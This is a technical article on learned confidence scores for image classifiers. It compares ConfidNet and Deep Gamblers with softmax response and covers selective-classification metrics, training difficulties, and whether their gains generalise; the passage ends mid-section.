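# Learned confidence estimators such as ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers, and whether their gains generalise

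## What a confidence score is for and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as healthy tissue or tumour. Even very accurate classifiers get some pictures wrong, and in many uses a wrong answer does far less harm if it comes with a warning. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give two examples in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently tell whether something blocks the road, and a hospital should pass control to human doctors when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. Both need a number for each prediction that tends to be higher when the prediction is correct. This number is called a confidence score, and using it to identify a classifier's wrong predictions is called failure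 detection.

A standard classifier supplies one at no extra cost. Its last layer computes a raw value z for each of K classes, and the softmax function converts these values into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The network predicts the class with the largest number. That number can also serve as the confidence score, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) call softmax response in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Other papers call it "maximum class probability" or "maximum softmax probability". If a network gives a photograph 0.7 for ape, 0.2 for bear and 0.1 for dog, it predicts ape with a softmax response of 0.7.

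The softmax response can be a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that it averaged 80% on wrong predictions. It was much better at separating correct predictions from wrong ones, giving a randomly chosen correct prediction a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered it as a baseline and hoped later research would surpass it.

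A confidence score can itself be trained. The best-known attempts, ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers, both date from 2019. ConfidNet adds a confidence head, a set of extra layers that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Deep Gamblers gives the classifier one extra output for abstaining and trains it together with the ordinary classes. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ConfidNet, argues that because softmax response is by construction the largest output, it tends to be high for errors too, so the scores of right and wrong predictions overlap. The paper reported that ConfidNet beat softmax response in every setting tested, across four collections of small images and one set of road scenes. It remains open whether such gains hold on new data, on images that differ from the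 training images, and on other network architectures.

### Abstaining below a threshold

A confidence score becomes useful once somebody sets a threshold. The classifier answers when the score reaches the threshold and abstains when it falls short, an arrangement known as selective classification. Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier answers. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs alone:

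selective risk = wrong answers given / all answers given

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, also lowers selective risk. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plot this for a network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and is harder than CIFAR-10. The network was wrong about 29% of the time when it answered on every image, but only about 6% of the time when it answered on the half with the highest softmax response.

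In practice, the threshold has to be chosen using labelled images held back for the purpose. Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a procedure that picks a threshold to meet a target error rate with high probability. With a target of 2% on CIFAR-10, their classifier answered on about 85% of fresh test images and got 1.5% of those wrong, compared with roughly 6.5% when it answered on every image. The guarantee assumes that the fresh images come from the same source as the images used to set the threshold.

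### Ranking is not calibration

This procedure uses only the order of the scores, which determines which predictions are rejected first as the threshold rises. Calibration is a different property. A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 are right. Either property can exist without the other. A classifier with 80% accuracy that assigned 0.8 to every prediction would be perfectly calibrated but useless for abstaining. Halving every score of a good ranker would ruin its calibration but wouldn't change any abstention decision if the threshold were halved too.

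The distinction matters in practice because many techniques improve one property and hurt the other. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) measured how well softmax response separated right predictions from wrong ones after training with popular calibration methods. With ordinary training, a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 scored a random correct prediction above a random wrong one 90.8% of the time. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly softened labels and has a reputation for good calibration, lowered this to 81.9%. The two properties can still be correlated on particular data. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that, when a model predicted 25 clinical conditions, abstention improved performance less on conditions with worse calibration on the positive cases, and sometimes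 reduced it.

For learned scores the upshot is that rescaling will not do. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves the set of accepted inputs exactly as it was. Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, divides all the raw class values by one constant. It can reorder some predictions, but in their CIFAR-100 experiments it barely moved selective performance. A real gain requires reordering with additional information, and they list learned correctness heads as one way to get it, next to ensembles of several networks. (Their own CIFAR-100 comparison included ensembles, which helped most, but no such head.)

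*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan, 2025) shows theoretically that a separately trained predictor of a model's loss, such as a confidence head, can improve on the model's own estimate only where the model fails multicalibration, meaning that its probabilities are off within some identifiable subgroup of inputs. Suppose that predictions with a softmax response of 0.8 are right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time on daylight photographs and 65% on night ones. A head that learns this difference can rank the night photographs lower. The same pattern may not recur in another collection of images, which is one reason to doubt in advance that gains will generalise.

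### Three measures of a confidence score

Selective risk at a single coverage describes one threshold. To compare scores in general, researchers mostly use summaries over all thresholds.

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is selective risk averaged over coverages. Geifman and colleagues rank the test predictions by confidence, compute the error rate for the top one, the top two, and so on up to the full set, and average these error rates. A lower AURC is better, but it can't reach zero unless the classifier makes no errors. For their CIFAR-100 network, even a perfect ranking would have left an AURC of 0.048.

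Failure AUROC is the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. The 93% and 81.9% above are failure AUROCs. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random ordering 0.5, regardless of the classifier's accuracy.

AUPR-Error measures how well a confidence score picks out the classifier's errors. Predictions are flagged in order from least to most confident, and the metric is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged predictions that are errors) against recall (the share of all errors flagged so far). Higher is better, but random flagging scores roughly the classifier's error rate, so comparisons across tasks can mislead. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, AUPR-Error rose from 43% on CIFAR-10 to 62% on CIFAR-100, while failure AUROC fell from 93% to 87%. Errors were four times as common on CIFAR-100, so a flagged prediction was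 more likely to be one. AUPR-Error was the main measure in the original ConfidNet experiments.

### A worked example

Suppose we test two classifiers on ten images each and rank each one's predictions from most confident (1) to least confident (10). Classifier A makes two errors, at ranks 4 and 9, and classifier B makes one, at rank 5.

Failure AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one correct and one wrong prediction, in which the correct prediction has the higher confidence. A has eight correct predictions and two wrong ones, which makes sixteen pairs. Three correct predictions rank above the error at rank 4 and seven rank above the error at rank 9, so A's failure AUROC is 10/16 = 0.625. B has nine pairs, and the correct prediction ranks higher in four of them, which gives 4/9 = 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from random ranking. AUPR-Error, computed as average precision, is also higher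 for A (0.39) than for B (0.17).

Selective risk tells a different story:

| Predictions accepted | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, A | 0 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/8 | 2/9 | 2/10 |
| Selective risk, B | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/8 | 1/9 | 1/10 |

The AURC, which is the mean over the ten coverages, is about 0.131 for A and 0.085 for B. B ranks its predictions worse, but it lets through fewer errors than A at three coverages and the same number at the other seven. B is therefore the better choice for anyone who cares about undetected mistakes.

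The disagreement comes from the difference in accuracy. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that when two models are equally accurate, one has a better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has a better risk-coverage curve throughout. This equivalence does not hold when their accuracies differ, and a method that alters the classifier usually alters its accuracy.

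The classifier's own mistakes supply the labels for the failure-detection test, so a method that changes the classifier also changes its own test. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue for AURC for this reason in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, the paper behind the FD-Shifts benchmark. They imagine several methods that assign identical confidence scores to the same images but affect training differently. The method that damages the classifier most can get the best failure AUROC, only because it has added errors that are easy to spot. Deep Gamblers is exposed to this problem because it trains the class outputs and the abstention output together. ConfidNet leaves the original classifier's predictions unchanged, so the problem does not affect its comparison with that classifier's softmax response.

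Comparisons with Monte Carlo dropout, another common baseline, are less direct. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time, runs the same image through the network several times (50 in Jaeger and colleagues' experiments) and averages the outputs. Averaging can change the predicted class, so the baseline is in effect a slightly different classifier with different errors. Other versions use the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty signal. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that one such version performed almost the same as softmax response on the CIFAR sets but much worse on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. At 60% coverage, its error rate on ImageNet was above 20%, against 10% for softmax response.

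### Objections to AURC

AURC also has a weakness because it penalises confident errors very heavily. When few predictions are accepted, a single error makes up a large share of them. In a set of ten predictions ranked from most to least confident, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 to the AURC and an error at rank 10 adds 0.010. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found an example on CIFAR-10 involving Deep Gamblers. Its score had higher accuracy and better ranking than a Monte Carlo dropout score, but a worse AURC. The cause was a handful of very confident failures, out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

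Their alternative, AUGRC, averages the share of all predictions that are both wrong and accepted, and it reduces to a formula in the two ingredients:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)²

For the worked example, this gives 0.080 for A and 0.055 for B, so the verdict does not change. On real data, however, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of thirteen confidence scores on five of six data sets, so small differences in AURC deserve little weight.

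Other fixes try to remove the effect of accuracy. Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering, but Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, note that the result still depends strongly on the classifier's error rate. In the worked example, B still has the better excess AURC, 0.075 to A's 0.100, despite its worse ranking. Their normalised version also divides by the excess AURC of a random ordering, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random. It gives 0.59 for A and 0.83 for B, which agrees with failure AUROC that A ranks better. Failure AUROC and normalised AURC show whether a head has learned to order predictions, while AURC and AUGRC show whether the whole system leaves fewer errors undetected. A paper that reports only the first kind of measure, without accuracy, could favour a system that ranks better but has a worse AURC, as A does in the example.

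### Images unlike the training images

Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, but the images a classifier receives in use often don't. Jaeger and colleagues sort these differences into types, using the example of an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears.

Under sub-class shift, the images show new varieties of known classes, such as an ape of a breed absent from the training set. This shift also includes known classes from new places or sources, such as tissue images from another hospital. Corruption shift degrades the image through noise, blur, weather effects or compression, as when a photo of a bear is out of focus. Under new-class shift, the image belongs to no class the classifier was trained on. Such images range from mild cases, such as a meerkat, to extreme ones, such as a house number. The classifier can only answer "ape" or "bear", so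 every answer is wrong and abstaining is the only good outcome.

Softmax response already performs worse under such changes. Rabanser and Papernot found that as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, a selective classifier's accuracy fell further below what a perfect ordering would achieve. A confidence head adds a second point of failure because it also learned from the original images. The classifier may make more errors, and the head may get worse at placing them near the bottom of the order.

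## ConfidNet: a second network that predicts the probability of the true class

ConfidNet learns to estimate the true class probability (TCP), the softmax probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For the photograph that received 0.7 for ape, 0.2 for bear and 0.1 for dog, TCP is 0.7 if the animal is an ape, the same as softmax response. If it is a bear, TCP is only 0.2, but softmax response is still 0.7.

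The true class probability (TCP) equals the model's highest class probability when the prediction is correct, and is lower when the prediction is wrong. On the CIFAR-10 test images, Corbière and colleagues found hardly any overlap between the TCP values of correct and incorrect predictions. But computing TCP requires the correct label, which isn't available when a confidence score is needed, so ConfidNet predicts TCP from the image.

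Standard training minimises cross-entropy, which for a single image is −log(TCP). A network that predicts TCP is therefore in effect predicting how large the classifier's training loss would be on that image.

### Two guarantees and the gap between them

TCP has two guarantees for a classifier with K classes. Corbière's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), gives full proofs, each of which fits in a few lines.

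If the true class probability (TCP) is above 1/2, the prediction is correct. The probabilities sum to one, so every other class has a probability below 1/2, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest probability.

If TCP is below 1/K, the prediction is wrong. The K class probabilities sum to one, so the largest is at least 1/K and must belong to a class other than the true one.

When the TCP is between 1/K and 1/2, the prediction can be either correct or wrong. This range is a single point with two classes, but with K = 100 it runs from 0.01 to 0.5. Suppose a classifier gives the true class 0.02 and spreads the remaining 0.98 evenly over the other 99 classes, a little under 0.01 each. Its prediction is correct with a TCP of 0.02. On another image it gives the true class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so its prediction is wrong with a TCP of 0.49. No threshold on TCP can accept the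 correct prediction and reject the wrong one.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) object in *TCPα* that the gap widens with the number of classes, and that confidence estimates are most needed when there are many classes. The gap does widen, but most of the widening has happened by ten classes. It is 0.40 wide for K = 10, 0.49 for K = 100 and 0.499 for K = 1,000. How often TCP falls in the gap matters more. Corbière and colleagues attribute the small overlap on CIFAR-10 to overconfidence. Modern networks put nearly all their probability on one class, so TCP is close to 1 when they are right and close to 0 when they are wrong.

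Both guarantees hold for the true TCP, but not for ConfidNet's estimate of it. The thesis describes a failure on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The classifier read a 3 as a 9 with a softmax response of 0.93, so the true class had a probability of at most 0.07. ConfidNet estimated it at 0.74. That is lower than 0.93 and would help somewhat in a ranking, but anyone who applied the first guarantee to the estimate would have accepted a wrong answer as certainly right.

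Corbière and colleagues also propose a normalised variant, which divides TCP by softmax response:

normalised TCP = p(true class) / p(predicted class)

Every correct prediction now scores exactly 1 and every error scores less, so on paper the gap disappears. The authors warn that this target may be harder to learn because all correct predictions must map to a single value. Singh and colleagues point to a different weakness, which is that near misses get almost full marks. The error above, with 0.49 for the true class and 0.51 for the predicted one, has a normalised TCP of 0.96. Their own target, TCPα, leaves correct predictions at 1 but enlarges the denominator for errors:

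TCPα for an error = p(true class) / [p(predicted class) + p(true class) + α]

This keeps the target for every error below 1/(2(1 + α)), for any number of classes. With α = 0, the target for the near miss falls from 0.96 to 0.49. As α grows, the targets for errors approach zero, and TCPα becomes, in the limit, a binary label for whether the prediction is correct.

### Building and training the network

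Training starts with an ordinary classifier, fitted with cross-entropy and then frozen. Its penultimate layer turns each image into a list of numbers called features, from which the last layer computes the class values. ConfidNet passes the same features through five dense layers, in which every unit computes a weighted combination of all the previous layer's outputs. The final layer ends in a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. In the thesis's experiment on depth, the intermediate layers have 400 units each, and three layers were enough to beat softmax response on SVHN. For road scenes, where the classifier labels every pixel, convolutions that process each position separately replace the dense layers.

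The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the actual TCP, averaged over the N training images:

loss = (1/N) × Σ (estimate − TCP)²

The training images are labelled, so each image's TCP can be read off the frozen classifier's output. In the thesis, this phase lasts 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and uses the same random image distortions as the classifier's own training. Corbière keeps the version with the best AUPR-Error on a validation set, so the method also needs some held-out labelled images.

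A second phase adjusts the features. The classifier learned them to tell classes apart, so they may not be ideal for telling right predictions from wrong ones. Changing them inside the classifier would change its predictions. Corbière and colleagues therefore give ConfidNet its own copy of the encoder, the part of the network that produces the features, and adjust only that copy.

They fine-tune the copy cautiously, for only a few epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million or less. They also switch off dropout, because its random noise could push the copy too far from the original. With dropout left on, fine-tuning brought no improvement.

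Before fine-tuning, ConfidNet adds only a few small layers to the classifier's computation. Fine-tuning uses a copy of the encoder, so afterwards each image must pass through two encoders. The journal version, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), states that this doubles the total computation, and for that reason compares ConfidNet with an ensemble of two classifiers. ConfidNet was better at detecting errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still includes ConfidNet among its training methods and describes it in the same way, as a regressor of TCP on a trained classifier's features.

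### What a perfect regressor would output

The derivation below shows what ConfidNet's output would mean if training succeeded completely, with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit any function. It is not taken from the ConfidNet papers, but it uses only their loss.

Some images are ambiguous, so that the same blurred picture could show an ape or a bear. For a given image, write q_k for the true probability that the label is class k, and p_k for the probability the classifier gives to class k. If the label turns out to be k, the target is p_k. The target is therefore a random quantity that takes the value p_1 with probability q_1, the value p_2 with probability q_2, and so on. Squared error is smallest when the estimate equals the average of the target, so the ideal output is

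ideal estimate = q_1 p_1 + q_2 p_2 + … + q_K p_K

Now suppose the classifier is calibrated in the strongest sense, with p_k equal to q_k for every class. The ideal estimate becomes the sum of the squared probabilities, and that sum does not always rank predictions by their chance of being right:

| Class probabilities | Chance that the prediction is right | Ideal TCP estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
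| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44 |

The second prediction is more likely to be right, yet a perfect ConfidNet would reject it first. Softmax response would rank the two correctly with no extra training. The sum of squares is higher when a classifier narrows the answer down to a few candidates, even if it can't choose between them.

In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove that the best abstention rule for any fixed classifier accepts inputs in order of expected loss, lowest first. If all errors count equally, the expected loss is the probability of error. They call a score "proper" if it preserves this order, and one of their methods learns such a score by training a model to predict the classifier's loss on each example. ConfidNet also predicts a loss, but it uses a transformed cross-entropy instead of the simple error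 count that selective risk measures.

A binary target avoids the mismatch. If the head's target is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, the average target is q for the predicted class, which is the probability that the classifier is right. Ideal training with this target produces a proper score whether or not the classifier is calibrated.

The flaw in TCP disappears with two classes, because the sum of squares rises whenever the larger probability does. With more classes, it mostly affects doubtful predictions. A prediction with a 70% chance of being right and the other 30% spread thinly over many classes scores about 0.49, just below the 0.5 of an even split between two classes. But among predictions that are about 90% likely to be right, the sum of squares can misorder only pairs whose chances differ by roughly half a percentage point or less, so a user who accepts only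 very confident predictions would hardly notice the flaw.

Some evidence also suggests that the sum of squares works well on real classifiers. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) uses it directly as a confidence score, computed from the softmax output without any training, and reports that the method beats softmax response on image and sentiment data. Real classifiers are not perfectly calibrated, so a score that would be inferior in the ideal case can still perform better in practice. The sum of squares also raises a problem for ConfidNet, because if the classifier were calibrated in this strong sense, ConfidNet could at best reproduce the sum of squares, which takes one line of code to compute from the softmax output.

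A learned head can help only where p and q differ, as they do in practice. Suppose an overconfident classifier gives its chosen class a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, when the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The ideal TCP estimate is 0.686 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.689, close to the true 0.7, while softmax response is 0.98. When nearly all the predicted probability is on one class, that class contributes most of the sum, so the ideal TCP estimate almost equals the chance of being right. The theoretical defect is therefore smallest for the overconfident networks that ConfidNet was designed for. But in these networks TCP itself is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so it differs little from the binary target it is meant to improve on.

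### Too few mistakes to learn from

The argument so far assumes unlimited data. In practice, the head learns about errors from the classifier's mistakes on its own training set, which are few. Cross-entropy is −log(TCP), so minimising it pushes TCP towards 1 on the training images. Once the classifier has fitted them, the head's target is almost constant.

Suppose a classifier gets 990 of 1,000 training images right with a TCP of 0.99 and the other 10 wrong with a TCP of 0.05. A head that outputs 0.98 for every image has a mean squared error below 0.01, although it cannot rank any two images. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the ten errors, so the head has to give those images lower scores to reduce it much further. A five-layer network can do so by memorising them instead of learning anything they share with future errors.

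If the classifier makes no training errors, TCP equals softmax response on every training image, and a head that copied softmax response would have zero loss. The head can learn something beyond softmax response only from the targets of misclassified images.

The 2019 paper notes that few errors are available for training ConfidNet because deep networks overfit. The journal version lists this as a limitation and suggests that aggressive image distortion might generate artificial errors. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns that ConfidNet and similar methods may fail when training accuracy is high, because few or no misclassified examples remain. Granese and colleagues cite the same scarcity as a reason not to train an error detector at all.

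The remaining training errors may also be unrepresentative of the errors the classifier makes on new images. On CIFAR-100, the VGG-16 classifier used by Corbière and colleagues was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of validation images, so most of its mistakes on new images are of a kind it no longer makes on the training set. An ambiguous training image that it has memorised gets a TCP near 1, and the head learns to be confident about similar images. This mismatch between training and use exists even when the new images come from the same distribution as the training images.

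The obvious remedy is to train the head on images that the classifier has not seen. Corbière and colleagues tried this with 10% of the training data held back, and detection got worse on every image-classification set except CIFAR-100, where it improved very slightly. This is less surprising given the number of errors available to the head. At the accuracies above, the classifier makes about 2,000 errors on the 45,000 CIFAR-100 images used for training and about 1,700 on the 5,000 held back, so the head sees a similar number either way. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where accuracy exceeds 97% on both parts, holding back a tenth of the images leaves the head with roughly a tenth of the errors. A larger held-out set would supply more errors but reduce the classifier's accuracy.

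The scarcity of errors is also the main reason Corbière and colleagues prefer TCP to a binary target. A right-or-wrong label treats a correct prediction made with probability 0.6 the same as one made with 0.99, whereas TCP distinguishes them, so every image carries some information about how difficult it was. They compare this to distillation, in which a small network learns better from a large network's full probabilities than from labels alone. In their tests, the binary target and two other alternatives did worse than TCP.

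This is a fair reply to the derivation above, which assumes unlimited data and so doesn't show which target works better with a few hundred errors. With very few errors, a binary head has almost nothing to fit and may end up close to a constant. A TCP head can still learn to imitate softmax response, which is a decent score. But the extra information TCP provides on correct predictions is softmax response itself, which the user already has. It can keep the head from doing badly, and perhaps steady its training, but it adds nothing new about which confident predictions are wrong.

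A head trained on TCP can even have a lower AUPR-Error than softmax response. Singh and colleagues trained heads on a classifier that identifies ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, from 30-second recordings. Its errors were not especially rare, at about one for every eight correct predictions. A head trained normally on TCP reached an AUPR-Error of 25.4%, about half the 50.6% of softmax response, although its failure AUROC was slightly higher (85.1% against 83.6%). When they included 20 errors in each training batch of 64 recordings, and gave extra weight to errors from classes where errors were rare, the head's AUPR-Error rose to 83.1%.

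So the difficulty depends partly on how the head is trained, not only on the number of errors. But the gain seems fragile. With their own TCPα target, the same balanced batches raised AUPR-Error from 74.3% to 96.0%, whereas adding duplicates of the errors to the training set lowered it to 29.9%. Both methods show the head the same mistakes more often, and it is hard to see why their effects are opposite. A head this sensitive to how it is trained may need retuning for each new classifier.

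Their second task, detecting vocal ornaments frame by frame, had relatively more errors, about one for every two correct predictions. On this task, a head trained on right-or-wrong labels beat the TCP head, with an AUPR-Error of 81.6% against 76.6%, and TCPα beat both. The theory predicts that right-or-wrong labels will do better than TCP when errors are common, but one comparison on one data set isn't enough to confirm the theory.

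The training errors also come from a single source of data. When Corbière and colleagues adapted ConfidNet to a classifier transferred from computer-generated street scenes to real ones, they expected its estimates to be much less reliable on the real images. They therefore added another network, trained to identify which kind of scene a map of confidence scores came from, and trained ConfidNet to produce maps that this network would misclassify. This requires unlabelled images from the new source during training, which a user who doesn't know what kind of data to expect will not have.

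Singh and colleagues took the head they had trained on ragas with TCPα and balanced batches and applied it unchanged to recordings from another collection. Its failure AUROC fell from 99.5% to 62.6%, well below the 80.6% that softmax response achieved on the same recordings. Fine-tuning the head on 5% of the new collection's labelled training examples raised its AUROC to 98.2%.

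## Deep Gamblers: an extra output for abstaining, trained as a bet

Unlike ConfidNet, which starts from a finished classifier and leaves its predictions unchanged, *Deep Gamblers* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds abstention into the classifier's training. It adds one output to a classifier for m classes, so the softmax produces m + 1 numbers that sum to one. The extra number is the reservation score, and a high value indicates an uncertain prediction. After training, the user rejects every image whose reservation score exceeds a chosen threshold, so the same trained network can be used at any coverage.

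Adding the output is easy, but cross-entropy would give the network no reason to use it. No training image has the label "abstain", so any probability placed there would be wasted. Ziyin and colleagues therefore change the loss:

gambler's loss = −log(p_y + p_abstain / o)

Here p_y is the probability on the correct class, p_abstain is the reservation score, and o is the payoff, a constant that the user chooses before training. The loss counts a fraction 1/o of the probability on the extra output as if it were on the correct class, whatever that class is. A network that abstained completely would have a loss of log(o) on every image, the same as an ordinary classifier that gave the correct class a probability of 1/o. Ziyin and colleagues' best single model on CIFAR-10 used o = 2.2, which makes that probability 0.45.

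Abstaining therefore limits the loss on images that the network can't classify, but increases it on images that it can. This is an example of loss attenuation, in which a model can reduce its loss on an example by outputting high uncertainty, but incurs a penalty for doing so.

### The horse race with reservation

The loss comes from the theory of gambling. Suppose m horses run a race and a winning bet on any of them returns o times the stake. A gambler puts a fraction of her money on each horse and keeps the rest in her pocket. If horse y wins, the race multiplies her money by

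o × (fraction on horse y) + (fraction kept)

Over a series of races these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, showed why a gambler might maximise the expected logarithm. Staking everything on the likelier outcome each time gives the highest expected wealth, but almost certainly ends in bankruptcy eventually. A gambler who maximises the expected logarithm will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who keeps betting a different fraction, and stay ahead.

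Ziyin and colleagues treat each training image as a race, the classes as horses and the softmax outputs as the shares into which a gambler divides her money. The logarithm of her return, o × p_y + p_abstain, differs from the logarithm of p_y + p_abstain/o only by the constant log(o), so the network with the lowest gambler's loss is also the gambler whose wealth grows fastest. If she must bet all her money, her best strategy is to bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning, regardless of the payoff, and the loss reduces to ordinary cross-entropy.

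With a reserve, the payoff o matters, and the problem is only interesting when o is between 1 and m. If o is below 1, even a winning bet returns less than the stake, so the gambler should keep everything. If o is above m, she can spread her money evenly over all the horses and profit whichever one wins, so she should keep nothing. Ziyin and colleagues state this as a theorem, which one reviewer, in NeurIPS's reviews of *Deep Gamblers* (2019), called "kind of obvious" for much the same reasons. The theorem still matters in practice because it limits the choice of payoff, which has to lie between 1 and 2 in a two-class problem.

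Within the range, a higher payoff favours betting over abstaining. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020), a follow-up that writes the payoff as λ, remarks that a higher λ encourages abstention, but its theorems imply the opposite, in agreement with the original paper.

### How the loss weakens the pull of hard examples

Training adjusts each raw output value according to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. A negative gradient means that training pushes the value up. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the raw value of the correct class is p_y − 1. Under the gambler's loss it is

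p_y − p_y / (p_y + p_abstain/o)

Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.05 and has a reservation score of 0.6, with a payoff of 2.2. The denominator is 0.05 + 0.273 = 0.323, and the gradient is 0.05 − 0.155 = −0.105. Cross-entropy with the same p_y would give −0.95, so this hard example pushes the correct class's logit up only about a ninth as strongly as it would under cross-entropy.

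The remaining negative gradient, −0.245, goes to the abstention output and raises its score. An easy example keeps most of its influence on training. If the correct class has probability 0.9 and the abstention output has 0.05, the correct class's gradient is −0.075, compared with −0.1 under cross-entropy.

*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* demonstrates this effect directly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 80% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. A network trained with cross-entropy memorised every label and reached only 19% accuracy on clean test images. With the gambler's loss, the network fitted about 30% of the training labels and reached 76% on the test images. Reservation scores on the training set were mostly below 0.5 for correctly labelled digits and higher for mislabelled ones. So the network does learn less from examples that are inconsistent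 with the rest, but a wrong label is a much cruder kind of difficulty than a blurred or ambiguous photograph.

Training raises an image's reservation score if the correct class holds less than 1/o of the probability that the network has not reserved, and lowers it if the class holds more. With o = 2.2, the threshold is about 45%. Late in training, a modern network gives the correct class far more than that on nearly every training image, so the loss pushes almost all the reservation scores on the training set towards zero.

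Deep Gamblers is therefore also limited by the scarcity of training errors, as ConfidNet is. Its one advantage is that its abstention output also learns early in training, when the network still makes many mistakes. How much of that early learning survives probably depends on when training stops. The follow-up describes a final stage of training on noisy labels in which the network slowly memorises even the wrong labels and its loss falls towards zero. A loss of zero requires p_y = 1, so the reservation score must be zero.

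### When the network learns only to abstain

A low payoff can also make training fail from the start. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Ziyin and colleagues found that with any payoff below 6.3, the network converged to the trivial solution of abstaining on every image. With a payoff of 6.3 or higher, it trained at least as well as an ordinary classifier.

This is a failure of training, because complete abstention is optimal only for images whose most likely class has a probability below 1/o, which is 16% when o = 6.3. Hardly any CIFAR-10 photographs are that ambiguous. The follow-up's experiments show the same failure with noisy labels. With half of the MNIST labels corrupted, the correct digit still has a probability of about half, so betting should be better than abstaining at any payoff above about 2. Yet learning almost stopped at a payoff of 8.20, though it proceeded normally at 8.21.

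The gradient may explain this. An untrained network with ten classes gives the correct class about a tenth of the probability not placed on abstaining. If the payoff o is below 10, that share is less than 1/o, so training raises the abstention output on practically every image. Training raises each class output only on images of that class and lowers it on all others.

If all eleven outputs start equal and o = 2.2, the average gradient is −0.22 on the abstention output and +0.02 on each class, so abstention grows before the network has learned anything about the pictures. As the reservation score approaches one, the gradients on the class outputs shrink towards zero and learning stops. With o = 6.3, the initial push towards abstention is about a fifth as strong, which apparently gives the network enough time to learn some useful features.

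Ziyin and colleagues avoid the collapse by starting with cross-entropy and switching to the gambler's loss later. On CIFAR-10, they used cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs when the payoff was below 6.3. They used it for the first 50 epochs on SVHN, a set of house-number images, when the payoff was below 6.0, and on a two-class set of cats and dogs at every payoff. By the time of the switch, the correct class already has a large share of the probability on most images, so the new loss raises the reservation score only on the difficult ones. Jaeger and colleagues also pretrained this way, for between 3 and 50 epochs, on all six data sets for which they trained Deep Gamblers.

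The follow-up proposes another remedy, a payoff that the computer recalculates for each image during training:

payoff = (sum of the class probabilities)² / (sum of their squares)

This equals m when the network spreads its bets evenly over the classes and 1 when it bets everything on one class. The payoff therefore starts high, when abstention would be harmful, and falls as the network becomes confident about an image. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels corrupted, adding the schedule to the gambler's loss raised test accuracy from 40.6% to 51.9%, compared with 41.1% for cross-entropy. These results concern learning from noisy labels, and the follow-up did not test whether the schedule also makes the reservation score a better confidence score.

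### The ideal reservation

If training succeeded completely, as the analysis of ConfidNet also supposed, the reservation score would depend only on the true class probabilities of each image. Ziyin and colleagues remark that one can find this ideal score from the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which characterise the maximum of a function whose variables can't be negative. They don't give the formula, but Kelly derived it in 1956 for a racetrack that takes a cut of the bets.

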